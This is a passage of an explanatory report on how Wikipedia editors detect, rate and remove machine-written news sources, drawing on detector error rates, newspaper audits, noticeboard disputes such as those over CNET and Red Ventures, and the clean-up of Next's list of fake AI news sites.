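In general, if *p* is the share of sources that are machine-written, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written sources that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When machine-written sources are rare, this share depends mostly on *f*. The table compares the detector in the example with two others. One has an *f* of 0.5%, which was Gemini 4 Carbon's flag rate on recent news, assuming all of those flags were mistakes. The other has an *f* of 0.01%, which was Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on the standard tests.

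| Share of sources that are machine-written | Flags that are right: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | Catches 97%, wrongly flags 0.5% | Catches 97%, wrongly flags 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32% | 49% | 98% |
| 5% | 83% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 24% | 97% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row roughly matches the open web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .gov and .edu. About 98% of the example detector's flags on .com pages would be correct, compared with about 85% on .gov pages.

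Wikipedia's sources differ from a random sample of the web, though. Many are books, or articles older than ChatGPT, and almost none of those should contain AI text. An editor who runs every footnote in an old article through a detector will get mostly false alarms unless the detector almost never mistakes human writing for AI text. It makes more sense to skip anything published before late 2022 and concentrate on sites that already look suspicious for other reasons.

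A detector is also more useful on a publication than on a single article. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, a newspaper written entirely by people has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in a hundred articles, so one flag is very weak evidence. Five or more would happen only about once in 300 such samples, if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a newspaper's house style could trigger the detector repeatedly. An editor can check for this by running the detector on articles the newspaper published before chatbots. Wiki Education did something similar with old student work before adopting Pangram.

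### AI text in American newspapers

The audit by Russell and colleagues is the largest count of AI text in newspapers. They ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%.

False alarms probably explain very little of this. The researchers also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five. The same error rate in the news articles would produce about 170 of the 17,059 flags. Pangram's chief executive is one of the study's authors, but in a sample of articles, the rival detector GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98% of those labelled human and 78% of those labelled AI-generated. The researchers think the second figure is lower because the two detectors treat mixed text differently.

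Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish.

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. The samples are small, and AI may not account for the whole difference, since a newspaper with too few staff to write its own articles probably also has too few to check them. For an editor deciding whether to cite such an article, though, the error rate matters more than its cause.

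The audit is now more than a year old, and the newspaper figure has probably risen since. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all web pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Their figures cover every kind of page and include text that a person wrote and a model revised, so they can't replace the newspaper figure.

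They also found that AI text was most common on the sites with the fewest links from important sites (27.5% of pages) and least common on the most central sites (11.6%). The poorly connected sites belong mainly to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. The perennial sources list is unlikely to cover many of these sites.

### Ratings cover publications, but AI text appears in articles

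Wikipedia's ratings work well for a site like Argonaut, or for the machine-written news sites that the French outlet Next has listed. If a model writes every article and nobody checks any of them, a single rating for the publication is right for all of its articles.

The same method works less well at an established newspaper, where AI use varies between writers and sections under one masthead. Of the 34,608 writers in the American audit, only 1,453 had published anything that Pangram flagged. Advance Publications used AI for most of its weather reports (Pangram flagged 81% of them) and says so for some content. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 but 0.7% of news articles. Guest contributors wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces, and the newspapers' veteran columnists wrote almost none.

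A source's rating averages over such differences. Suppose that 5% of a newspaper's articles are AI-generated and that the error rates from the fact-check apply. About 7% of its articles would then contain a hallucinated claim, compared with 5% if people had written them all. Most editors would not notice a difference that small, let alone downgrade the newspaper for it. But if an editor cites one of the AI-generated articles, there is a 41% chance that it contains a hallucinated claim.

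A harsher rating has the opposite fault of excluding 95 articles to get rid of five. It can also be very disruptive. GreenC counted about 13,500 Wikipedia articles that cite the *Times of India* or its sister paper, the *Economic Times*.

Editors can narrow the problem by rating a publication separately by date or subject, as they already do for some. This would work for a company that automates its weather reports, but not for a single column that a guest wrote with a chatbot. Somebody has to judge that article itself. A citation that was sound when it was added may also lead to a different text now. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who seemed to have republished old human-written stories in AI-assisted versions.

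### Whether checked AI assistance is acceptable

Editors on Wikipedia's noticeboard discussed newspapers' use of AI in June 2024, after news that the *Washington Post* planned a division whose work would include "AI supported stories". The editor Silver seren distinguished between a newspaper that uses AI to structure an article whose facts and quotations people have verified and one that prompts a model and prints the result with minimal checking. Masem agreed that the *Post* would be fine if a human editor verified the facts.

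This seems right in principle. Wikipedia judges reliability partly by how a text is checked before publication, so it would be inconsistent to reject a thoroughly checked article because of the software used to draft it. Newspapers have long used automated templates for routine weather and sports reports. In the American audit, 43% of the flagged articles were mixed, so many journalists probably use AI alongside their own writing.

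GreenC objected that the checking might not happen, and compared the situation to Tesla's self-driving software, which is fine as long as the driver's hands are on the wheel. People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop paying attention. Another editor, Dronebogus, replied that bots do well at jobs that are hard to get wrong, and that humans make mistakes too.

The fact-check gives GreenC's worry some support. An invented quotation is about the easiest error for a newsroom to catch, since somebody only has to ask where it came from. If articles with such errors reached readers, nobody had asked. This doesn't count against newspapers that do check, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones do. So few newspapers disclose their use of AI that honest ones get little credit for disclosing it. The rule requires verifiable checking, which puts the burden on the publisher, who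 is the only one able to show what was done.

### Circular sourcing

Machine-written sources can also make Wikipedia's mistakes look like established facts through circular sourcing, in which a publication copies a statement from Wikipedia and editors then cite that publication to support the statement.

A well-known case, which Eric Randall described in *The New Yorker* in 2014, predates chatbots by many years. In July 2008 a student named Dylan Breves edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. The edit was a private joke and had no source, but nobody removed it. Writers who looked up coatis repeated the name, and it appeared in British newspapers and a university press book. Eventually the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 piece in the *Telegraph* as evidence for the name.

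By that point the statement would have passed a citation check, because the *Telegraph* is a real newspaper and its article contained the name. The only sign of a problem was that the statement had been in Wikipedia two years before the article that supposedly supported it. An editor can find this by checking when the wording first entered the page history and comparing that with the date of the source. If the statement is older and had no citation at first, the source may have copied it. Publishers can put any date on a web page, so an archived copy is better evidence of when the text appeared.

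Editors often see only the first half of the loop, when a published source copies Wikipedia. In June 2024 an editor reported to the noticeboard that an article on the news site The South African seemed to be copied directly from Wikipedia's biography of Des van Jaarsveldt. This had done no harm yet, but if somebody later cited the article in the biography, any mistake copied from the biography would appear to have a reputable source. The editor had asked about the article before, but the question had been archived without a reply.

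The coati's false name took about two years to get from Wikipedia into a newspaper and back, and chatbots shorten this loop considerably. According to Wiki Education's account of its September 2026 panel, chatbots now pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, and even obscure articles have become targets for people with something to promote. A reporter who asks a chatbot about a minor company may get a sentence that the company's publicist added to Wikipedia that week, with nothing to show where it came from.

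Content farms then republish the statement. A human plagiarist usually leaves some sentences recognisable, but a model can produce a dozen versions that share no wording, and an editor who finds them may take them for a dozen independent sources. Removing the original sentence from Wikipedia doesn't remove these copies, so another contributor can find them later and restore the statement in good faith, this time with citations.

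A promoter could also do this deliberately, by adding the claim, generating the articles and citing them from a second account. In either case, the defence is to count several websites that repeat a claim as one source until an editor can show that at least one of them got it from somewhere other than Wikipedia.

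## Discussing a source and agreeing on a rating

An editor who finds that a publication prints machine-written articles can replace one citation to it without asking anyone. To change how other editors treat the publication, the editor has to start a discussion at the reliable sources noticeboard and bring evidence that others can check.

### The opening post and the four options

According to the instructions on *Reliable sources/Noticeboard*, an editor should first search the archives and the perennial sources list, since somebody may have already settled the question, and then give the source, the Wikipedia article that uses it and the statement it supports. If the editor suspects that AI wrote the source, it helps to point to the mistake that raised the suspicion. The editor who brought the *Times of India* article with the wrong billionaire to the noticeboard linked to the article, an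 archived copy and the report it referred to, so anyone could compare them in a few minutes.

Editors should open a request for comment (RfC) to classify a source only if they cite it widely on Wikipedia and have discussed it repeatedly. A content farm that appeared last month won't meet that threshold, so editors have to deal with it in an ordinary discussion thread.

The opening post of an RfC contains little besides the question. In March 2025 an editor asked how reliable the Euro-Mediterranean Human Rights Monitor, an advocacy group, was. The post linked to an earlier discussion, stated that Wikipedia used the source 89 times, and offered four options:

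- **Option 1:** Editors can normally rely on the source.
- **Option 2:** Editors can use it under certain conditions, which the summary should state.
- **Option 3:** Editors should normally avoid it.
- **Option 4:** Editors should deprecate it.

The editor had a firm opinion of the group but argued for it in the survey section below the question, where participants choose an option and give their reasons.

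The options lead to every rating on the perennial sources list except blacklisting. Option 2 is listed as "no consensus", so readers must read the written summary to learn whether editors disagreed or attached conditions.

### Evidence and the closer

The best evidence against a source is usually a false article that anyone can open, along with the publisher's response to the mistake. In the 2025 RfC, one editor said that the *New York Times* had once wrongly reported that Iraq had or was developing weapons of mass destruction, and that Wikipedia still cites the newspaper everywhere. Another replied that the *Times* had later reviewed that reporting and acknowledged its failure, whereas the advocacy group had never corrected the disputed claim. The first editor asked why the group should correct a claim that nobody had refuted.

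Editors also rate a source more highly if good publications rely on it. One supporter of the group named 19 organisations and news outlets that had cited it, including Reuters and the BBC. An opponent objected that reports offered as confirmation of the disputed claim had taken it from the group. A supporter answered that three of them didn't mention the group. Settling such a point means reading each report, and it will get harder as models reword one report for many websites.

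The closer then weighs the arguments by how well Wikipedia's policies support them. A participant who writes only "per above" supports one side without adding a new argument for the closer to weigh.

Leaving a discussion unclosed can lead to another dispute. The reliable sources noticeboard's *Archive 430* (2024) contains a dispute over an RfC on NGO Monitor, an Israeli organisation that reports on advocacy groups. The RfC had gone into the archive without a conclusion. One editor thought the consensus was obvious and added the organisation to the perennial sources list, but another reverted the addition. Editors then took the RfC back out of the archive so that someone uninvolved could close it, and participants began repeating questions they had already discussed.

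### Ratings for part of a publication

Editors can rate a publication differently for different periods. Under the rules of the perennial sources list, if consensus changes because the source itself has changed, the new rating doesn't apply to anything it published before the change. If a reliable newspaper replaced its reporters with a chatbot in 2025, its articles from 2015 would still count as reliable.

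Editors normally split a source's rating at the date of an event anyone can look up, such as a sale. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6*, one part of the list, has two entries for the video game site Polygon. Editors rate it generally reliable up to May 2025, when Vox Media sold it to Valnet, a company that runs several content farms. Valnet promptly laid off most of the staff, and editors moved everything published since the sale to "no consensus" until they could see what happened to the articles.

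A source can also be rated more reliable for a later period than for an earlier one. According to the perennial sources list, most editors in a 2025 discussion considered the *Washington Free Beacon*, an American political site, generally unreliable under the editor who ran it until 2018 and generally reliable under the next one.

Other ratings depend on the subject or the type of content. Editors accept the Chinese magazine Sixth Tone for society and culture but not for politics. They accept staff articles in *USA Today* but not its "contributor content", which gets very little editorial oversight. An editor raised the problem in March 2024 after finding a contributor article that was essentially advertising. Masem replied that the newspaper's other articles were still fine as long as it labelled the contributor articles. Sam Kuru added that the label also appears in the web address, which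 makes contributor articles easy to search for, whereas an editor has to open a *Forbes* article to find out whether a contributor wrote it.

Editors can make an exception for one writer when they rate a publication. On the perennial sources list, they rate the German magazine *Der Spiegel* generally reliable, except for articles by Claas Relotius, which were fabrications.

Each of these limits works only if editors can tell which articles it covers. Dates, section labels and bylines make that easy. AI use usually leaves no such mark, so editors can't simply rate a newspaper's AI articles separately from the rest. They have to look for a visible sign that roughly matches the AI use, such as a change of owner or a shared staff byline.

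### How CNET lost its rating

Red Ventures, a digital marketing company, bought the technology site CNET in October 2020. According to the perennial sources list, company executives then pressed staff writers to treat advertisers more favourably in news stories and reviews.

By November 2022, CNET had begun publishing personal finance articles produced with a model built by Red Ventures. CNET's editors either published the model's output in full or worked parts of it into human-written text, according to *cnet pauses its practice of writing news articles with ai*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. More than 70 articles written by the tool appeared under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and CNET later had to correct over half of them.

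The news site Futurism exposed CNET's use of AI to write articles in January 2023. A few days later, on 18 January, the Wikipedia editor David Gerard opened a discussion of CNET, according to a Futurism article quoted by OSnews. He described the AI articles as "riddled with errors" in a post quoted in the Ars Technica report *AI-generated articles prompt Wikipedia to downgrade CNET’s reliability rating*. When he opened the discussion, Gerard had not yet found any of the articles cited in Wikipedia.

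CNET's management paused the experiment. By March 2024 the company was saying it had stopped publishing AI content, according to TechPowerUp (2024). The pause came too late for anyone who had already relied on the articles. An editor who cited one in December 2022 would have seen a staff byline on a respected site and had little reason to look further.

Editors divided CNET's history into three periods. They rate its technology articles from before October 2020 generally reliable. They have no consensus on October 2020 to October 2022, because of the pressure to please advertisers. They rate everything since November 2022 generally unreliable, because of the AI articles and the unresolved concerns about advertisers.

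The table counts the days from Gerard's post. It includes the later RfC on all of Red Ventures' sites.

| Event | Date | Days from Gerard's post |
|---|---|---|
| First known AI articles on CNET | November 2022 | 49 to 78 before |
| Futurism's exposé | January 2023 | A few before |
| Gerard's post | 18 January 2023 | 0 |
| Separate ratings for CNET | By the end of 2023 | At most 347 after |
| RfC on Red Ventures opens | 24 January 2024 | 371 after |
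| Last vote in that RfC | 4 March 2024 | 411 after |

Wikipedia's editors responded within days of the exposé, but they hadn't noticed the articles in the weeks before it. The time they then took to agree on a rating mattered less because the rating applies back to November 2022. An editor who reads the list today is warned even about articles that CNET published before the exposé.

Much of the press coverage of the downgrade appeared only in early 2024, during the RfC on Red Ventures, so readers could easily have thought Wikipedia had taken more than a year to react.

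### Whether to rate the owner or each site

The 2024 RfC grew out of a discussion of ZDNet, another technology site that Red Ventures had bought. The editor Chess proposed one rating for everything Red Ventures' sites had published while it owned them. The proposal left out sites with their own entries on the list, such as CNET, and several sites that Red Ventures had sold to the company Fandom in 2022, including GameSpot and Metacritic.

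Editors had found some of the evidence by reading ZDNet. JPxG, who later opposed the proposal, had noticed that an article on the best Linux desktops still contained notes from its editor. Chess added that the article had several factual mistakes and that ZDNet apparently republished it every year at the same web address. Chess also linked to ZDNet articles that promoted deals on the site of a retailer, StackCommerce, but weren't declared as sponsored, although ZDNet did declare other paid articles.

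The evidence about how the company worked came from journalists. Futurism had reported that Red Ventures used AI in the same way at other sites, such as the personal finance site Bankrate, and had published leaked messages encouraging staff not to disclose it. Chess quoted the company's director of search engine optimisation comparing disclosure to "telling the IRS you have a cash-only business". The Verge had reported on the pressure to give products better reviews.

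The best evidence for the company also came from journalists. In August 2023 the *New York Times* had run travel guidebooks through an AI detector and found "next to no chance" that AI had written the ones from Lonely Planet, which Red Ventures owned. Bilorv objected that detectors can't be reliable, since a model could use the detector to test its own output. That is a good reason to worry about deliberate evasion, but Bilorv gave no evidence that Lonely Planet had tried it.

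Editors can find a bad article themselves, but they can't see a company's internal messages. The case against Red Ventures was unusually strong because reporters had spent months reporting on the company. Editors will have much less evidence if no reporter looks into a publisher.

Chess argued for rating the owner, Red Ventures, mainly because the same people and software produced the articles on its different sites. One executive was responsible for financial content at CNET, Bankrate and CreditCards.com, and one editor was in charge of AI content for all the company's properties. If editors banned BestColleges.com, Red Ventures could publish the same kind of article on OnlineMBA.com or one of its many other education sites. Chess feared "a death by a thousand cuts" if each site needed its own discussion. Wikipedia editors also tend to wait for other publications to criticise a source, and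 by then the company may have moved on to another site.

JPxG called the proposal an "authoritarian overreaction", arguing that editors would be condemning dozens of sites without evidence against most of them, merely because they found checking too much work. JPxG also asked what counts as owning a site, for example whether a company owns a newspaper if it has 40% of the shares and nobody else has more. P-Makoto thought the long list of exceptions showed how loose the category was, and preferred to mention the company's record whenever one of its sites came up.

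JPxG also doubted that Red Ventures cared how Wikipedia rated it, but was probably wrong, or at least too confident. A former Red Ventures employee told Futurism that CNET's downgrade could "put a huge dent in their SEO efforts", meaning their attempts to rank well in search engines.

Chess pointed out that editors already treated the *Epoch Times* and the Russian broadcaster RT as groups. JPxG replied that the outlets in those groups had never been independent of their parent, whereas Red Ventures had bought established publications. Another editor suggested that the same reasoning would cover the talk shows owned by Rupert Murdoch. Chess said that a single rating for Murdoch's News Corp would be nearly impossible because the *Wall Street Journal*, Fox News and HarperCollins books are so different. Chess also doubted that Murdoch used one AI system for both Fox and the *Journal*.

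That answer suggests a sensible test: an owner's record is good evidence about a site if the owner's staff and procedures also produce that site's articles. By this test, Chess had a strong case about the websites but a weak one about printed guidebooks.

The editor Red-tailed hawk argued for the guidebooks on 31 January, a week into the discussion. Wikipedia's article on driving in Madagascar relies on Lonely Planet, they wrote, and other detailed coverage in English of transport in Africa's former French colonies is hard to find. Chess, another editor, agreed to limit the proposal to web content. None of the ten participants who had already backed option 3 had mentioned print in their votes. Of the five who backed option 3 or 4 afterwards, four limited their vote to websites or made an exception for print.

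Of the 22 editors who stated a preference, 15 wanted option 3 or 4, six rejected the proposal and one chose option 2. Several would have accepted deprecation, but Red-tailed hawk pointed out that the edit filter for deprecated sources works from web addresses. These sites' addresses don't contain dates, so the filter couldn't distinguish old articles from new ones.

Editors agreed that Red Ventures' online properties are generally unreliable from the date it acquired them, but reached no consensus on its print publications. ZDNet kept its good rating only for articles published before October 2020. If editors had only counted votes, they could have reached the same result for the websites, but they might well have rated the print guidebooks unreliable too.

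JPxG's question about ownership soon became a practical one, when the publisher Ziff Davis bought CNET in August 2024. Editors held another RfC on CNET in 2025, and in the middle of that year the list still rated the site as generally unreliable, with a note that the reasons might no longer apply. A rating with a start date but no end date continues to cover a publication under new owners until somebody makes the case for changing it.

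### Other publications that used AI

Editors have been more lenient when the evidence covered less of a publication's work. Examples include the June 2024 discussions of the *Washington Post* and the *Times of India*, and the discussions of *Sports Illustrated*, most recently in 2025.

| Publication | Evidence about AI | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Ventures sites | Leaked messages, press investigations and editors' own examples | 22 stated a preference | Websites generally unreliable after acquisition |
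| *Washington Post* | A plan for "AI supported stories" | At least 4 | Still generally reliable |
| *Times of India* | One article that named the wrong donor | At least 3 | Still "no consensus", with a note about AI |
| *Sports Illustrated* | Product reviews written by AI with little or no human oversight | Not given in the list, which links to four discussions | "No consensus" for articles since June 2019 |

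Editors had only a plan from the *Post* to examine, not a faulty AI article. They left the *Post*'s rating unchanged, which was consistent with some editors' view that AI assistance is acceptable if people check the facts.

The *Times of India* already had a cautious rating because of its poor reputation for fact-checking and its paid articles. Editors kept that rating and added that the newspaper "may have published at least one AI-generated article". The caution is appropriate, since editors never established in the discussion whether a person or a model had made the mistake.

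*Sports Illustrated* is the closest comparison to CNET. A new owner, Maven, took over in June 2019 and hired low-paid contractors, and the magazine's quality gradually declined. In November 2023 it emerged that AI had written some of its product reviews. Yet editors settled on "no consensus", one step above CNET's rating. This may be because, according to the list's summary, veteran writers recognised as experts still work there and remain reliable case by case.

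This seems fairer to the veteran writers, but it makes more work for anyone who wants to cite the magazine. According to the list, editors should make sure that an article was not produced by AI or by uncredited authors using the byline "SI Staff". They can easily check the byline, but it is much harder to rule out AI in an article with a named author.

In these four cases, the severity of the rating seems to depend on how much of the publication the evidence covers and whether its ordinary reporting also suffered. The number of participants is less informative. The *Post* and the *Times of India* drew short discussions partly because there was less to discuss, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the number of participants.

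Editors will probably hold more of these discussions about highly regarded publications. *Discussion report* (2025), in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, described a noticeboard discussion of the magazine *WIRED* in which language models were relevant. *WIRED*'s generally reliable rating dated from 2018. The list marks a rating as stale after four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion, but editors normally assume that it still holds. Many good ratings are therefore based on discussions from before newsrooms had chatbots.

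### AI-written comments

People discussing a source can also use chatbots, which is a particular problem because the process depends on arguments. A chatbot can write a long, confident argument for any rating, with references to Wikipedia's policies, and the person who posts it may not have read any of the publication's articles.

Other participants then have to answer the comment, or the closer may think nobody could. If it links to supposed errors, somebody has to open the links. Like an AI-written article, the comment may take a minute to produce and an hour to check.

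Editors already object when one person dominates a discussion, which they call bludgeoning. In the 2025 RfC on the advocacy group, one editor was warned about this and replied that they had written 9 of the 36 comments, and 6 of the 27 in the survey section. Both shares are below the one-third that editors treat as a warning sign. Someone using a chatbot could also write less than one-third of the comments but still post most of the text.

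*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes an English Wikipedia rule on comments, nominations and opening statements that are "obviously generated (not merely refined)" by a language model or similar technology. Other editors may strike this text, which puts a line through it, or collapse it into a box that readers have to click to open. Such text may also lead to the early closure of a formal discussion that is irrelevant or disruptive.

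The rule allows editors to hide obviously generated comments, but it does not require them to or ban chatbots from discussions. It exempts comments that a model has only refined, which helps people who know a publication well but write English poorly, including those best able to judge foreign newspapers. Wikipedia's essay on large language models strongly discourages people from using a model to write comments without disclosing it.

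Evidence that anyone can check is equally good whether a person or a chatbot finds it. If a chatbot finds a real article with an invented quotation, a sensible editor would repost the link even after collapsing the chatbot's comment. But participants also give opinions based on experience, for example that a newspaper's local reporting has been accurate for years, and such an opinion is worth something only if somebody actually has the experience.

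The rule catches careless users more easily than careful ones. Someone who shortens the chatbot's text and removes its stock phrases will probably escape notice. The closer looks for arguments and broad agreement among perhaps twenty people, so someone with several accounts could make one opinion look like the independent judgment of four or five editors. Chatbots make this easier by writing each comment in a different style.

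Editors may also be falsely accused of using AI. The Signpost reported a large increase in disputes involving language models by October 2025. A large share of the conduct disputes on the administrators' noticeboard for incidents concerned either the misuse of a model or an accusation of it. In a heated argument about a source, an editor can easily avoid answering an opponent's comment by calling it AI-written, and collapsing the comment hides the argument. The closer can still read a wrongly collapsed comment, but only if they take the trouble to open it.

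## Removing and blocking sources judged unreliable

When editors rate a publication generally unreliable, existing citations to it stay in place until someone opens each article and deals with them. Editors can also set up software to discourage or block new citations.

### Marking and replacing citations

The mildest measure is a warning script, a small program that colours links to poorly rated sites on Wikipedia. Only editors who install it see the colours, and the article itself doesn't change. The script works from a list of web addresses, so it misses sites that nobody has added yet. It also colours some links that are acceptable.

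A tag is visible to everyone who reads the article. The tag for deprecated sources links to the perennial sources list and, according to Wikipedia's *Template:Deprecated inline/doc*, also puts the article in a maintenance category for other editors to work through. It includes a question mark, which an editor can remove if there is no doubt that the source is deprecated and the use inappropriate. Placing a tag takes seconds, but readers continue to see the doubted statement until another editor checks it.

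Replacing the source takes longer because the editor has to find a better one that contains the same statement. If there isn't one, the editor can delete the statement along with the citation. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page supports this, saying that editors may reasonably assume a statement is wrong if only a deprecated source reports it. Some true statements will be lost this way, especially on local subjects that few publications cover.

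Deleting the citation but keeping the statement is the worst choice. The article looks cleaner but is harder to check, because readers can no longer see that the statement came from a tabloid or a content farm.

### Deprecation and the Daily Mail

Deprecating a source usually adds two automatic checks to its bad rating. A bot reverts links to the source if an unregistered user or an account less than seven days old added them. More established editors get a warning when they try to save a citation to the source, and can cancel the edit or save it anyway. The edit filter that triggers the warning also labels the edit, so other editors can find it later.

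An experienced editor needs only one extra click to get past the warning. The bot causes more trouble for newcomers, because it may undo a legitimate citation before anyone has checked it.

In 2017 the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, became the first source that editors deprecated. They concluded in an RfC that it had a "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", and they confirmed the decision in 2019. Editors can still cite the newspaper for statements about itself, as they can with other deprecated sources, although news reports called the decision a ban. Some editors also accept old issues as historical sources, but they can't rely on the newspaper's website to reproduce those issues faithfully.

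The decision left existing citations in place. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page tells editors to review each one separately and not to remove them indiscriminately. Editors have since completely removed some deprecated sources from articles, but not others. The page doesn't give the number of *Daily Mail* citations that remained. Counting links would overstate the problem because the total would include permitted uses and links to the *Charleston Daily Mail*, an unrelated newspaper that once used dailymail.com.

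### The blacklist

The spam blacklist is the strongest measure. The software compares every link an editor adds with the patterns on the list and blocks the edit if one matches. Wikipedia's spam blacklist guideline describes this as a last resort against spammers. Editors should first consider whether restricting who can edit the page or blocking the account that adds the links would solve the problem. The English Wikipedia's list applies only to that edition, while a global list covers all Wikimedia Foundation projects.

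A blacklist pattern can cover part of a site. Editors blacklisted only the articles that the Russian news site Lenta.ru has published since 12 March 2014, the date of a mass dismissal of its staff. They could do this because Lenta.ru, unlike Red Ventures' sites, includes the publication date in its web addresses.

Blacklisting a site doesn't remove existing links to it, because the software checks only new links. The software also doesn't detect citations that lack a clickable link. Articles throughout the encyclopedia can therefore still rely on a blacklisted site.

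The main drawback of blacklisting is that it blocks legitimate uses. Breitbart News, an American political site, is both deprecated and blacklisted. Editors may still cite it for its writers' opinions, but each link needs approval first. The blacklist can also interfere with routine repairs. If a vandal deletes a paragraph that contains a blacklisted link, the software may block editors from restoring it.

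Editors often blacklist a site mainly for reasons other than unreliability. They blacklisted Breitbart because people persistently abused links to it, and the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, in 2025 because of evidence that it planned to expose the identities of Wikipedia editors. The case of the health site Healthline is more relevant to machine-written sources. Editors decided in 2023 that its frequent medical errors could endanger readers, so they deprecated it, blacklisted it and called for the removal of existing references.

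### How Next finds machine-written French sites

On the English Wikipedia, editors usually apply these measures after discussing one publication at a time. They would need a different approach for the thousands of machine-written news sites that the French outlet Next has listed. Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist there, noticed the first ones in early 2024, when Google Alerts sent him to unfamiliar sites whose reporters turned out not to exist. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) gives several of his early counts. Others come from *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) and *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a joint statement by Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France.

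| Date | Sites found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 75 | Jordaan |
| September 2024 | Over 250 | Jordaan |
| December 2024 | Over 500 | Jordaan |
| January 2025 | 1,000 | Truong |
| July 2025 | Over 4,000, including at least 100 in English | Waugh |
| July 2026 | Over 15,000 | Jordaan |
| November 2026 | Nearly 20,000 | Truong |

The number of such sites has certainly grown, but Next has also become better at finding them. Its free browser extension warns people when they open a listed site and lets them report others, and users have submitted more than 5,000 reports. Finding one site can also lead to many more. Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 operators had launched over three-quarters of the sites, and that about 100 of them ran more than 20 news sites each.

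Manach doesn't use AI detectors, because he thinks they make too many mistakes in both directions. He looks for several signs that point the same way:

- **Authors.** He checks whether the named journalists exist, which some operators try to fake with false LinkedIn profiles, and how much they publish. He has seen one byline on 500 articles in a day.
- **Publisher.** He reads the site's legal notice to see whether a real media company is behind it, and what else that company publishes.
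- **Ownership.** He looks up who registered the web address and what other addresses they own. He also looks for other sites with the same advertising account.
- **Writing.** He considers whether the articles rely heavily on the formatting, question-and-answer sections and tone typical of chatbots.

This is a good method for Wikipedia's purposes because three of the four signs also help show whether anyone at the site could be checking the articles.

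The ownership check also helps explain how the list could grow so quickly. Sébastien Gavois, who develops the extension, told a user in a reply about *Alerte sur les sites GenAI* that Manach adds the sites by hand. Between mid-July and mid-November 2026, the list grew by nearly 5,000 sites, or about 40 a day. One person couldn't investigate 40 unrelated publications a day, but could add a network of 200 sites after tracing them to the same operator. The risk is that Manach could list a site that employs journalists because its operator also runs automated ones.

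According to Waugh, some sites replaced their journalists with AI without telling readers, so editors need to check an article's date before removing it as a source.

### The check of 800 sites

In 2025 Next gave Wikipedia's volunteers a list of just over 800 of its sites that Wikipedia articles cited, so they could decide whether the sites were acceptable sources. Truong reports that these checks found no false positives, which the partners regard as confirming Next's method.

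If the volunteers really examined all 800 sites, finding no mistakes is strong evidence that few sites were listed by mistake. If 0.4% of Next's entries were wrong, the chance of checking 800 and finding no mistake would be about 4% (0.996^800). The true rate is therefore probably lower than 0.4%, or fewer than nine mistakes among 2,187 sites.

The calculation assumes that the volunteers would have recognised a mistake. But they were deciding whether a site belonged in an encyclopedia, and they would have been right to reject a content farm with underpaid human writers too, so a rejection doesn't show that AI wrote the articles. The joint statement also doesn't explain how thoroughly they examined each site.

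The result may not hold for the rest of the list either. The 800 sites came from a much shorter list, before Next was adding dozens a day, and sites that Wikipedia cites may differ from those it doesn't. One user wrote in a review on Mozilla's page for *Alerte sur les sites GenAI* that the extension works rather well despite false positives. The user gives no examples, so this is weak evidence, but still a reason to keep checking samples of newer entries.

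Checking listed sites also can't show how many machine-written sites Next has missed. An article may still depend on such sites even if none of its references are on the list.

### The workload of the December clean-up

By November 2026, Wikipedia had found references to 2,187 of the sites on Next's list, about 11% of the total. On 12 November, Next and Wikimédia France announced a partnership to clean up the encyclopedia and block such sources in future. According to LaLIST, volunteers planned to clear 31 sites in December. Neither partner appears to have published results by 5 December, a few days into the clean-up.

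The 2,187 sites account for more than 30,000 references and footnotes, or about 14 each on average. If an editor needs five minutes for each reference, the whole job would take about 2,500 hours. About 80 volunteers would have to work an hour a day throughout December.

The five-minute figure is an assumption. Removing a reference from a sentence that already has two good ones may take one minute, while finding a replacement in a library database could take half an hour. The job would take 1,000 hours at an average of two minutes per reference, and 7,500 hours at fifteen.

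Thirty-one sites with the average number of references would have about 425 references in total, which would take volunteers 35 hours to work through. That is a realistic target for a month, but it covers only 1.4% of the 2,187 sites, and at that pace the whole list would take nearly six years. Volunteers could remove a much larger share of the references in December by choosing the most-cited sites, since a few sites probably account for a large part of the total.

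Many of the repairs may be easier than finding a new source from scratch. Manach found that the early sites often translated articles from real news organisations such as Politico and Euronews, or had AI paraphrase them. An editor who finds the original article can cite it instead, after checking that it contains the statement, since the AI version may have added it.

A respectable newspaper isn't always a safe replacement, though. Waugh describes a false story, published on AI-generated sites and repeated by human journalists elsewhere, that cars over ten years old would soon need an annual inspection. An editor who replaced the AI site with one of the journalists' articles would have kept the false claim and cited a source that looked more reliable.

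### Which references to check first

With this much work, the order matters. Editors could begin with the sites cited most often, those cited in the most-read articles, or those used for statements about living people. The table shows three hypothetical sites, again at five minutes per reference.

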